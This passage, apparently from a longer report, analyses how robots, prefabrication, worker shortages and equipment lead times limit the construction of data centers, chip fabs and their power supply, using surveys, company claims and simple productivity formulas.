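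In August 2026, Bedrock announced its first excavators working without an operator in the cab, on projects in Texas and Nevada. According to Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, they do rough work such as clearing ground and preparing for foundations, and request help when they get stuck. Bedrock says its machines are approaching human productivity. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that the millions of cubic yards cited in the announcement are totals for whole projects, not the amount the robots dug, and describes the robots' reliability as unresolved.

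An excavator has one operator, so a driverless one saves at most one worker per shift, minus the time someone spends helping when it gets stuck. If one person can supervise five machines, the saving is four fifths of a worker per machine. That could still matter, because Bedrock says an operator needs five years or more to master an excavator.

Once the concrete slab is in place, workers mark and drill thousands of holes to anchor the server racks and the supports for overhead pipes and cables. August Robotics makes a wheeled robot that marks floor plans, and has worked with the toolmaker DEWALT to add a drill to the same base. *9 weeks to 9 days* (Oitzman, 2026) reports the two companies' claim that four robots cut marking and drilling from eight or nine weeks to between seven and nine days, and the cost per hole from more than $60 to about $20. DEWALT gives a slightly smaller saving, from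 seven weeks to seven days, in Construction Executive's *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers*. Other trade publications repeat such figures, but they come from the same companies and are not independent confirmation.

DEWALT also says that the robots shortened ten data center projects by a total of 80 weeks, according to Building Design+Construction's *A new downward-drilling robot helps speed data center construction*. That is an average of eight weeks per project, which is about all the time saved on drilling. The claim can be right only if the rest of the work could not proceed until the drilling was done. If electricians could have worked in another hall in the meantime, the robots shortened the project by less.

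The companies estimate that the robots freed 21,000 hours of labor in their first six months. If those hours came from the same ten projects, each project saved about one worker-year. Based on the ratio Chmura cites, a 20-megawatt data center takes 20 to 120 worker-years to build, so the robots would save 1 to 5 percent of the labor. They would save a smaller percentage of the cost. DEWALT puts the number of holes in a data center at 1,000 to 10,000. Saving $40 on each of 10,000 holes comes to $400,000, while a 20-megawatt building costs at least $178 million.

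To see what a robot does for a whole project, suppose that it affects a share s of the labor hours and makes them m times as productive. Output per hour of labor then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/m).

| Share of labor hours affected | Twice as productive | Ten times as productive | No labor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

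Doubling productivity in 80 percent of the work therefore raises overall productivity far more than eliminating labor from 10 percent of it. The formula also assumes that people can move to the remaining tasks, but an excavator operator can't quickly become an electrician.

### Wiring, pipe fitting and commissioning

A drilling robot needs a clear floor and a digital plan, but electricians work without either. Heavy cable bends and twists as a crew pulls it through overhead trays and around corners, so its position is hard to predict, and the crew has to notice when it snags. At each end an electrician strips the insulation, fits a connector, tightens it to a set torque and tests it.

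Buildings never match their drawings exactly, and rigid pipe can't bend to make up the difference. Pipe fitters therefore measure the actual gap, cut a piece to fit and join it, often overhead or in a tight space between other crews' work. Then they test it for leaks. A robot that could weld pipe perfectly on a bench would still need a way to reach the joint.

Commissioning is the last round of testing before the servers go live. Engineers start each piece of equipment separately, then test the whole system by simulating failures. For example, they cut the outside power supply and check that the batteries carry the load until the generators start, and that the cooling recovers before the servers would overheat. Software can run this test and record the results. But if a generator does not start, someone has to find out whether the cause is the fuel, a sensor, the wiring or a control setting,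 and a different contractor may be responsible for each. As with unplanned repairs in a fab, these faults are too varied to train a robot on.

### Moving work into a factory

Builders can move some of this work from the site to a factory. Manufacturers deliver modules with switchgear and batteries, or pumps and heat exchangers, already installed along with their wiring and pipes. A substation's control room can also arrive preassembled. Site crews still pour the foundations, set the modules and transformers in place, connect them and test the result.

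Meta (2025) has set a target of three to four days for putting up the small buildings that house signal amplifiers along its fiber-optic routes, including the equipment inside. Construction must also use little concrete and depend less on cranes. Nobody has set such a target for a full-size data center, which needs far more power and cooling.

Prefabrication replaces labor in two steps. In a factory, people can repeat the same job at a fixed station with good light and the parts within reach, which usually takes fewer hours. Once the job repeats, the factory can buy robots for it. The first step pays if

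site hours × site wage > factory hours × factory wage + extra costs,

where the extra costs cover transport, stronger frames and the connections between modules. Suppose that assembling a cooling module takes 1,000 hours at $100 on site, or 700 hours at $70 in a factory. The factory saves $51,000 on labor. If the extra costs are $40,000, only $11,000 remains. If robots later do half of the factory work for a negligible cost, the saving rises to $35,500.

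In housing, the extra costs of prefabrication have usually offset most of the gain. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, explains that a factory has to break a building into sections small enough to ship and strong enough to survive the trip. Transport is so expensive that the factory can serve only customers within about a day's drive, and local rules and sites vary even within that area. According to Goldman Sachs, prefabricated homes made up about a third of new American housing at their peak between 1960 and 1970, and now make up 5 percent.

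Data centers should suit factory-built modules better than houses do. A power module is worth much more per ton than a section of a house, so it can be shipped farther, and one company may order the same module for many sites. Finishing a few weeks earlier is also worth more when expensive chips would otherwise sit idle.

Solar builders can avoid the transport problem by setting up factories at the construction site. MIT News describes a pilot project in which machines from Charge Robotics assembled whole sections of a solar farm this way. Terabase Energy sells a similar automated platform, and the developer Matrix Renewables is using it on part of a 457-megawatt project in Texas, according to *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026). Assembly still happens on site, but at fixed stations where robots can do more of the work.

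Prefabrication can also make construction seem more automated than it is, because some of the work only moves to the module maker's payroll. Outsourcing maintenance has the same effect for a fab. Moving the work still helps where local electricians are scarce, because the factory can be in another state or country.

### Running a finished data center

A data center needs few people per megawatt once it is running, partly because most of the monitoring is done by software. Sensors send temperatures, power use and faults to a control room that can be in another city. If a server fails, software can shift its work to another.

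AI can control the cooling as well. A model uses the weather and the servers' workload to predict how temperatures will respond, then adjusts pumps, fans and chillers within limits engineers set. Google gave such a system direct control of cooling in some of its data centers in 2018. This mainly saves electricity. It replaces little labor because conventional software already ran the equipment from minute to minute.

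Robots have made less progress with repairs. Meta is testing several, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. A pair of two-armed robots has been trying cabling work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, and others in New Albany, Ohio, are learning to reseat loose components, according to tbreak's summary of the same reporting. The robots are slower than technicians, need time to recharge, have trouble with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them. One worker estimated that a robot that could swap cables successfully might take over up to 80 percent of some workloads, but no robot has done so yet.

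Moving equipment is easier to automate. Techstrong IT reports that some of Meta's robots already transport server racks and track inventory. Meta has also tried motorized carts for moving fully loaded racks, which TechRadar notes staff could not move alone. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google is testing robots to handle hard drives. Microsoft Research is developing robots that clean and install optical fibers and plug in the small devices that connect them to servers.

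Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026), an article written partly with AI, describes robot inspection patrols as practical today. It describes cabling as difficult and risky because a small mistake can cause an outage. It says replacing server parts is more feasible in racks designed for robots. It predicts that basic repair work will become partly autonomous within two to four years, but that this will take longer in existing data centers with a mix of old equipment.

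Repair robots could save more money by getting servers back into use sooner than by replacing technicians. In the earlier example of a 1,000-megawatt campus, all 250 staff cost $25 million a year. Suppose that the servers cost $30 billion and last five years, and that 1 percent of them are waiting for repair at any time. The idle servers then cost $60 million a year, more than twice the payroll. If robots halved the waiting time, they would save $30 million a year even if every technician kept their job.

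A robot that works more slowly than a technician could still finish a repair sooner if it is already in the right aisle. Microsoft Research says typical repairs take many hours to days, and much of that time may pass before a technician is free. Technicians would still have to deal with leaks, replace pumps and batteries, service the generators and handle faults that the robot can't identify. As in a fab, these rare jobs limit how far an operator can cut its staff.

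### The construction productivity record

Productivity in American construction has improved very little for decades, despite many inventions. Potter cites a McKinsey estimate that value added per hour of work grew by a factor of 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing and 16.1 in agriculture. Building 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labor in 1962 and takes about 86.5 today. Goldman Sachs calculates that construction productivity has fallen by 0.6 percent a year since 1965, while productivity in the whole economy has grown by about 1.6 percent a year. Over 60 years, those rates amount to a 30 percent drop in construction and a rise of nearly 160 percent in the whole economy.

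Some of the decline comes from poor measurement. A modern house has better insulation and more bathrooms than one from the 1960s, and official statistics may not count all of the improvement. After correcting for such problems, Goldman Sachs finds that productivity fell by 0.3 percent a year between 1990 and 2024 instead of 1.0 percent. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) also finds a real decline, and the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) notes that studies using various other methods agree. Prefabrication could create a new distortion, since statistics credit productivity gains in a module factory to manufacturing, not construction.

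Potter's main explanation is that builders rarely repeat the same job often enough to make it efficient. Sites, climates and local rules differ, and much of the knowledge about how to fit the parts together is in workers' heads. A contractor who tries a new method has to pay for extra design and training, and risks a large cost overrun if it fails. Robots that can adapt to each site would reduce this problem, but so far builders have mainly used robots where there was already little variation.

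In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) blame land-use restrictions for the stagnation. Homes built per construction worker were flat from 1900 to 1940, rose sharply after the Second World War and fell steeply after 1970. The postwar rise shows that construction can become more productive. As local rules tightened, projects became smaller, and so did the firms that built them. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, adds that smaller firms invest less in new technology. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that residential builders would be about 60 percent more productive if they were as large as manufacturing firms, assuming that half of the observed link between firm size and productivity is causal.

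This explanation is encouraging for data centers and solar farms, which are huge projects with wealthy customers and large contractors. These contractors can spread the cost of a robot over many sites, as Blattner is doing. But robots can't speed up permits, and Goldman Sachs finds that approval delays are the most harmful kind of land-use regulation.

Goldman Sachs also points to a lack of innovation. Bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers were all available by the 1950s, and machines have stayed at about 10 percent of construction costs since the 1970s. New technology has added an estimated 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 1965, while regulation has subtracted 0.7. Robots could increase technology's contribution. How quickly depends partly on competition, because good methods spread slowly if the best firms don't grow at the expense of the others. Goolsbee and Syverson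 find that states with more productive builders do not gain a larger share of the country's construction.

The latest figures show no recovery in construction productivity. Zarenski (2026), a construction analyst, reports that the volume of construction fell by 4 percent in the first ten months of 2025 while employment rose by 0.5 percent, so output per job fell by more than 4 percent. This is weak evidence about technology's effect, because firms often keep workers through a short slump and most of the large robot projects came later.

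Much of the long record also comes from housing, so it is an imperfect guide to data centers. Even so, productivity would plausibly improve slowly compared with the growth of AI. If robots doubled productivity in 30 percent of the work over ten years, output per hour would rise by about 1.6 percent a year. That would match the whole economy's average since 1965 and be a remarkable change for construction. But if data center capacity doubled every year, builders would still need almost twice as many workers each year.

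## What building projects and surveys show about worker shortages

A builder who can't find enough workers can buy machines, move work into a factory, raise pay, bring in people from elsewhere or wait. The choice is a rough test of whether machines can replace workers, since a builder who could easily use machines would have little reason to wait. On recent American projects, builders have mostly brought people in, raised pay and accepted delays. But problems with permits and suppliers also delayed some of these projects, and much of the evidence of a shortage comes from employers, who would benefit from having more workers to choose from.

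### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. Insiders cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's US Fab Faces Delays From Workforce Shortage and Covid* said the project was soon three to six months behind, mainly because TSMC had trouble recruiting experienced staff. In July 2023, during the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, chairman Mark Liu postponed production to 2025. He said too few workers had the expertise to install equipment in a fab, and that TSMC was sending technicians from Taiwan to train local crews.

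About 12,000 people worked at the site each day in 2023, according to *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023), so it did not lack workers in general. Installing tools, however, is a much narrower skill. A large fab can have 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, according to Semiconductor Digest. Few Americans had installed tools recently, because the last major domestic chip plant had come online in 2013, according to Goodman's *18,000 reasons it's so hard to build a chip factory in America*.

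TSMC responded mainly by moving workers. Goodman reports that it brought in more than 500 experienced workers from Taiwan. Half of the construction workers came from Texas, which added relocation and housing costs, according to Wen-Yee Lee of Reuters.

Arizona's construction unions denied that there was a skills gap. Their leader, Aaron Butler, wrote that local workers had built fabs for Intel for 40 years and that the unions had supplied all the hours TSMC requested, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. He accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in foreign workers it could pay less. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since TSMC wanted visas and the unions wanted the jobs. Both could be right, because a union can fill every requested hour with skilled people who have never installed the tools in question.

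The fab began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. That was earlier than Liu had forecast and within the year TSMC originally planned, so the shortage probably delayed production by months rather than years.

### Separating labor from other causes

TSMC started building its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022, a year after it started the one in Arizona. The Kumamoto fab began volume production on schedule in late 2024, TrendForce reports, so it took about a year less than the Arizona fab. Labor can't explain all of the difference, because the Kumamoto fab uses older and simpler manufacturing technologies. The influx of workers also strained Kumamoto's infrastructure, and TSMC delayed its second fab there, according to Fortune (2025).

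Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* includes a comparison of typical schedules across regions by Exyte, a company that builds fabs.

| Region | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

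An American fab takes 19 months longer to complete than a Taiwanese one. Eight of those extra months come before construction starts, while companies design the fab and apply for permits, so more construction workers would not shorten this stage. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that every step in Arizona requires a permit and takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post. *No Permits No Fabs*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, adds that fabs need special permits for many of their chemicals and gases.

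The other 11 months come from construction, partly because Taiwanese crews work around the clock. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, finishing in 24 months takes an average of 7,500 to 10,000 workers. Finishing in 13 months takes about 14,000 to 18,000, unless experienced crews need fewer hours. Taiwan may therefore build faster because it has more workers available at once, not because it replaces them with machines.

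Experience probably saves hours. Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz said that Taiwanese drawings contain half as much detail as Western ones because crews who build fabs every day don't need the rest. Owners can lack experience too. Goodman describes a fire protection engineer who told TSMC that its Taiwanese design needed more sprinklers in Arizona. According to the engineer, a manager dismissed the warning, and the later correction cost six figures.

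Suppliers were another obstacle. Wei said that chemicals cost five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, so TSMC shipped sulfuric acid to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona. This raised costs. Wei also blamed gaps in the supply chain for some of the delay but did not say how much.

TSMC's second Arizona fab shows how flexible such schedules can be. Construction Dive (2023) reports that the company postponed production there from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, citing a shortage of skilled workers and problems securing US government funding. It later settled on the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. Focus Taiwan reports that the building was complete by April 2026. Stronger demand could not have brought the date forward if the number of workers had strictly limited the schedule.

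The shortage has not deterred TSMC from expanding either. In July 2026, during the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, enough for perhaps four or more additional factories. In a remark about equipment suppliers, not workers, the chief financial officer said that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion.

### Data center campuses

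A 250,000-square-foot data center can require about 1,500 skilled tradespeople, according to PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy*. Introl gives a much lower figure of about 850 construction workers for each very large project, and PwC does not relate its figure to power capacity. Electricians are especially scarce because chip factories need them too. A large chip factory can have around 10,000 workers on site each day, according to the chip industry association SEMI, which says that these factories and data centers compete for the same limited pool of tradespeople.

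The best-known report of a delay concerns data centers that Oracle is developing for OpenAI under a $300 billion contract. *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (Bloomberg Law, December 2025) cited unnamed people who said that Oracle had moved some completion dates from 2027 to 2028, largely because of labor and material shortages. Oracle said that none of the sites it needed to meet its commitments were late. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has advised data center operators, told Fortune (2025) that the shortages were "perfectly plausible." He suggested that one of the delayed sites might be in a remote part of New Mexico, where a builder would have to bring in most of its workers.

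Even if the report is right, it does not separate delays caused by labor shortages from delays caused by material shortages. Oracle might have had to wait for transformers even with 1,000 more electricians. The case is therefore weak evidence that a lack of workers alone can delay a large campus by a year.

Builders in Georgia, the busiest state for data center construction in mid-2026, are also relying on beginners. Boyd Worsham, head of the National Center for Construction Education and Research (NCCER), said that contractors put young people who have never been on a construction site on the country's biggest projects, where they feel overwhelmed (Hansen (2026), in *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*). Such hiring immediately increases the number of workers but adds far fewer who can wire a switchboard without supervision.

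### What contractors reported in 2026

The largest recent survey is Associated General Contractors' *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), which the trade association conducted with NCCER. In July and August 2026, 1,830 people at American construction firms answered at least part of it. Among firms with openings for electricians, 81 percent had difficulty filling them, the highest figure for any craft. The figures were 79 percent for mechanics and 77 percent for heating and cooling technicians. Because nearly every trade was hard to hire for, the survey is weak evidence about which one limits a project.

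The wording also makes the shortage seem to be worsening faster than the answers show. Associated General Contractors emphasizes that 88 percent of firms with craft openings found them "as hard or harder" to fill than a year earlier, but that figure combines the 50 percent that said harder with the 38 percent that said about as hard. The share that said harder still rose clearly, from 38 percent in the previous survey.

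Other answers suggest a small improvement. Forty-two percent of respondents said that a shortage of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects, down from 45 percent, and half said that candidates lacked the necessary skills or licenses, down from 57 percent. Worker shortages were the most common cause of delay, ahead of electrical equipment at 29 percent, but the survey did not measure how long the delays lasted.

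Twenty-eight percent of the survey's respondents had worked on data centers in the past year. They most often named the availability of workers or subcontractors as the main challenge on these projects. Fifty-eight percent said that data centers had increased competition for skilled workers, and 49 percent reported pressure on wages. Associated General Contractors says in one place that these two percentages are of firms "reporting on" the effects, and in another that they are of contractors doing data center work. If the second description is right, the percentages are based on at most about 510 respondents.

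Associated General Contractors' *2026 Construction Hiring and Business Outlook Report* (2026) gives similar results from an earlier survey of 951 respondents, conducted in November and December 2025. More than 80 percent of firms that planned to hire had difficulty finding qualified workers. Evidence from data center employers themselves is more limited. According to *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026), the staffing company Kelly Services reported an acute shortage of skilled workers, but the company presented this finding alongside a salary guide for employers who might become its customers.

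### Shortages and pay

Employers often call it a shortage when they can't find enough workers at the pay they offer. If pay adjusted freely, it would rise until enough people took the jobs or enough builders gave up on hiring. Pay can be slow to rise because contractors have often already agreed on a price for the project, and a raise for new hires may force them to pay existing staff more too.

The pay rise that would end a shortage is roughly

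pay rise = shortage ÷ (supply response + demand response),

where the responses are the percentage increase in available workers, and the percentage decrease in workers that builders want, for each 1 percent rise in pay. Suppose builders want 10 percent more electricians than they can find. If both responses are 0.2, pay has to rise by 25 percent. If training and new methods raise the supply response to 1 and the demand response to 0.3 over five years, a rise of about 8 percent is enough. A shortage can therefore be severe at first and still become manageable, even if builders never find it easy to replace electricians with machines.

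Official figures for September 2026 show a tight construction labor market without runaway pay growth. Hourly pay was 4.3 percent higher than a year earlier, employment was up 1.3 percent, and unemployment was 3.5 percent, according to Associated General Contractors' *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). Pay rose faster than in the labor market as a whole, but Engineering News-Record's *2Q 2026 Cost Report* (2026) notes that construction pay increases have been shrinking since a peak in 2023.

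These figures cover all construction trades, so the rise for electricians could be much larger. Oxford Economics cites reports that workers with specialized skills can double their wages by moving to data center projects. It also finds that building costs rose more than 7 percent in a year in markets such as Dallas and Pittsburgh, compared with 3.9 percent nationally. Materials also affect costs, but the pattern suggests the shortage is concentrated in certain places and specialties.

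Contractors are responding to the shortage with higher pay and more benefits. In the 2026 workforce survey, 55 percent of firms said they had raised base pay for craft workers by more than they did the year before. Some also offer data center workers extra benefits on and off the site (Obando, 2026, *‘It’s about taking care of people’*). Much of this spending probably moves workers between employers without increasing the total workforce. That helps data centers, whose owners can outbid a school district or a housing developer, but it doesn't solve the shortage for construction as a whole.

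Associated General Contractors has an interest in reporting a shortage. It uses the survey to ask the government for more training money and a temporary visa program for construction workers, both of which would give its members more applicants without higher pay. NCCER, its partner in the survey, works on construction training. The answers may still be accurate. Immigration enforcement has reduced the workforce at some firms, and 12 percent of respondents said workers had left or stayed away because of actual or rumored enforcement. But changes in pay and completion dates are better evidence of a shortage than the share of employers who say hiring is hard.

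### Training time and workers from other construction

An American apprenticeship for electricians usually takes four or five years, most of it paid work on job sites. Apprentices are useful before they finish, but experienced electricians have to supervise them and check their work. *Labor squeeze prompts revised construction workforce strategies* (Obando, 2026) reports that contractors have begun to spend more on training. In the workforce survey, 35 percent of firms had started or increased such spending in the past year.

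Many beginners don't stay long enough to benefit. In the same survey, 83 percent of firms had lost some new field workers within 90 days, most often because the job did not match the workers' expectations. Associated General Contractors expects that even large new investments in training would take years to produce enough workers.

Five-year apprenticeships can't supply workers fast enough for an industry that doubles every year. If data center construction doubled annually, it would be 32 times as large by the time an apprentice who started today finished training. Contractors would have to decide how many apprentices to train long before they knew whether the demand would last.

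Workers from other kinds of construction can fill the gap sooner. A commercial electrician knows how to pull cable, install conduit and test circuits, and may need only some extra training on high-power equipment and data center procedures. Many of these workers could become available, because 55 percent of firms in the survey had at least one project other than a data center canceled, postponed or scaled back in the previous six months. Kelly also suggests recruiting from telecommunications and electric utilities. That could backfire if it takes line workers away from the power lines that the data centers need.

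Oxford Economics expects data centers to make up only 4.5 percent of American construction activity in 2030, so in principle they could draw many more workers from the rest of the industry. But four doublings would raise that share to 72 percent, and electricians would run short sooner. If a dollar of data center construction requires three times as much of electricians' time as a dollar of other construction, data centers would need about 12 percent of all electricians at a 4.5 percent share of activity, and about 40 percent after two doublings, at an 18 percent share.

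### Substitution over one year and over five

Builders have few ways to replace workers with machines within a year, because the design is usually fixed and crews know how to build it only with the tools they have. If Oberfield and Raval's values of σ for factories (0.21 at first, 0.34 after full adjustment) also hold in construction, doubling pay relative to the cost of equipment would lead builders to use only about 16 percent more equipment per worker at first and 27 percent more eventually. TSMC's decision to bring in workers from Taiwan and Texas is consistent with a low σ, although a single project isn't enough to establish it.

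Prefabrication in another region is the main exception. For a fab in Dresden, an Exyte company assembled pipes and ducts into modules of about seven by three meters in the Czech Republic, according to Exyte's *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision*. Builders have to plan for prefabrication early, so it helps little once crews on site run short.

Contractors don't seem to expect AI to replace their craft workers soon. About half of those in the 2026 workforce survey expected AI and robotics to benefit construction over the next five years. In their own firms, they expected AI to have its largest effects on estimating and bidding (67 percent), reviewing documents (66 percent) and scheduling (62 percent), all of which are office tasks.

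Builders have much better options over five years, because apprentices can finish their training, contractors can design for prefabrication and robots from the start, and crews can repeat the same building several times. If data centers' share of construction workers rose from 4.5 to 18 percent and the total workforce stayed the same, four times as many people would build data centers. If robots and prefabrication also doubled productivity in 30 percent of the work, output per hour would rise by 18 percent. With both changes, builders could complete about 4.7 times as much data center capacity per year as at the start, or growth of 36 percent a year. Doubling construction every year with the same fourfold increase in workers would require each worker to build eight times as much.

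## Equipment lead times and other limits that are not workers

A builder with unlimited electricians would still have to wait for equipment. In 2026 the makers of advanced lithography machines and gas turbines had years of unfilled orders. Part of that wait comes from labor in other companies' factories. The rest comes from physical processing, testing, permits and manufacturers' decisions about how much to expand. AI could reduce some of these delays much more than others.

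### What faster labor does to a schedule

If a share s of a project's duration T₀ depends on how fast people work, and that part goes m times faster, the project takes

T = T₀ × (1 − s + s/m).

In a hypothetical 36-month project, labor limits the speed of work for 60 percent of the time, or 21.6 months. If that part goes five times faster, it takes 4.3 months and the whole project takes about 19. The other 14.4 months would remain even if the labor took no time.

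| Share limited by labor | Labor twice as fast | Labor five times as fast | Instant labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.6 months | 27.4 months | 25.2 months |
| 60% | 25.2 months | 18.7 months | 14.4 months |
| 90% | 19.8 months | 10.1 months | 3.6 months |

The formula assumes that each step starts after the previous one ends. When steps overlap, faster labor may save no time. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. If such a data center depends on a turbine that arrives in five years, a faster construction crew would finish the building sooner, but the data center could not start operating any sooner.

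The formula also treats equipment lead times as fixed. A lead time includes both the time to make the machine and the wait while the maker fills earlier orders. A maker that doubles its output halves that wait, even if each machine takes as long to make as before.

### Lithography machines

Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type at about 65 machines in 2026. It planned to increase that by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years and was considering a larger increase for 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2030.

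Patel estimates that one gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced processor wafers, each of which goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of chips each year takes roughly 3.5 machines. Patel expects about 700 machines to exist by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

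TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that an EUV machine arrives more than a year after it is ordered. Building and testing it in ASML's clean rooms recently took about 22 weeks of that time, and ASML wants to cut this to 15 or 16. It plans to run fewer tests and use clean-room space it had set aside for research, neither of which requires a robot or a new invention. If clean-room space limits output, the shorter cycle would let the same rooms produce 38 to 47 percent more machines a year.

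The optics are harder to speed up. Carl Zeiss SMT, ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, can build the optical columns at just two German sites. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that ASML's annual report for 2025 lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit on ASML's output. For the newest generation of machines, Zeiss spends months machining each mirror and checks it in a purpose-built vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tons. Staff moved into the first building of Zeiss's current expansion four years after groundbreaking.

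Some of this is skilled labor. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, all so specialized that the company can't train replacements quickly. ASML also takes each machine apart, flies it to the customer, then reassembles and retests it, which takes many more months. An AI that could teach this work, or a robot that could do it, would help, but Zeiss would still need more polishing equipment, test chambers and buildings.

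Manufacturers' caution is another limit. Patel says that ASML and its suppliers have lived through booms and busts and do not believe the AI companies' forecasts. At the peak of the Covid boom, ASML could not meet all of the demand for its machines (van Gerven 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). In April 2026 its chief executive promised to do everything possible to avoid a repeat, but six months later ASML was forecasting a shortage.

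How quickly the forecasts changed is good evidence that caution was part of the limit. In March 2026 Patel expected ASML to make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. By July ASML was considering about 110 for 2028. Customers had committed to more orders in those four months, but there had been no breakthrough in optics. Zeiss also denies that it will hold up production. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that one of its executives said it could expand further if needed, but adds that mirror production is hard to scale and that Zeiss has been a bottleneck before.

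### Memory and packaging

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 170,000 DRAM wafers, nearly three times as many as all its processor wafers. A wafer of HBM stores a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

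The main delay appears to be factory space. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a newsletter article, reports that memory makers have run out of clean rooms for new machines and that one new memory fab will not produce wafers until the second half of 2028. Part of the wait for a new fab is for pipe fitters and tool installers to do their work, so the delay is partly a labor delay, as it was for TSMC in Arizona. Memory makers are trying to catch up, and in the first quarter of 2026 their orders at ASML exceeded those from processor makers for the first time (Mujtaba, 2026, *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*).

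Advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is a more encouraging case. Patel says the main bottleneck was packaging a couple of years ago, then power, and is now the chips themselves. Packaging is much simpler than making chips, so manufacturers could add capacity sooner. A shortage that looks like a hard limit can therefore end within a few years, although in this case the bottleneck only moved to a slower part of the supply chain.

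### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had 116 gigawatts under contract in mid-2026, up from 100 three months earlier. It was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Jaffe (2026) gives backlogs of 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. The length of the queue is roughly

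queue = backlog ÷ yearly output.

GE Vernova (2025) expected to reach a rate of 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, which would clear its backlog in 5.8 years. It shipped only 3 gigawatts in the second quarter, or 12 a year, and at that rate the backlog would take almost ten years to clear. Some of the backlog may disappear, because GE Vernova expected about half of its contracts at the end of 2025 to be reservations rather than firm orders.

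Most of a customer's wait is therefore time spent building other customers' turbines. GE Vernova has to expand its factories to shorten that wait, and by late 2025 it had added machines and hundreds of manufacturing workers (Utility Dive, 2025). This suggests that labor and equipment both limited output. Suppliers also have to increase production, since only a few foundries can cast the blades for the hottest part of a turbine.

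GE Vernova has a financial reason not to expand quickly. It expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50 percent higher than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). A company that expands too far gives up such prices and risks idle factories if AI spending falls.

Large transformers involve more handwork. Workers wind copper around a steel core, dry the insulation in a vacuum oven, fill the tank with oil and test the result at high voltage. Because utilities order many of them to their own specifications, factories can't easily build them in advance, and delivery often takes two years or more. Robots could take over some of the winding, especially if buyers agreed on standard designs, but they couldn't do much to speed up the drying and testing. Demand is also rising quickly. Data centers ordered $900 million of equipment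 from GE Vernova's electrical division, which makes transformers and switchgear, in roughly the first nine months of 2025, compared with $600 million in all of 2024.

Much of the wait for a grid connection is paperwork. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load, decides who pays for upgrades, obtains permits and then builds. AI could plausibly do the technical studies in days, but it could not shorten a legally required comment period or persuade a landowner to accept a power line. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, but they then have to wait for turbines unless they choose solar panels and batteries.

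### Machine shops deep in the supply chain

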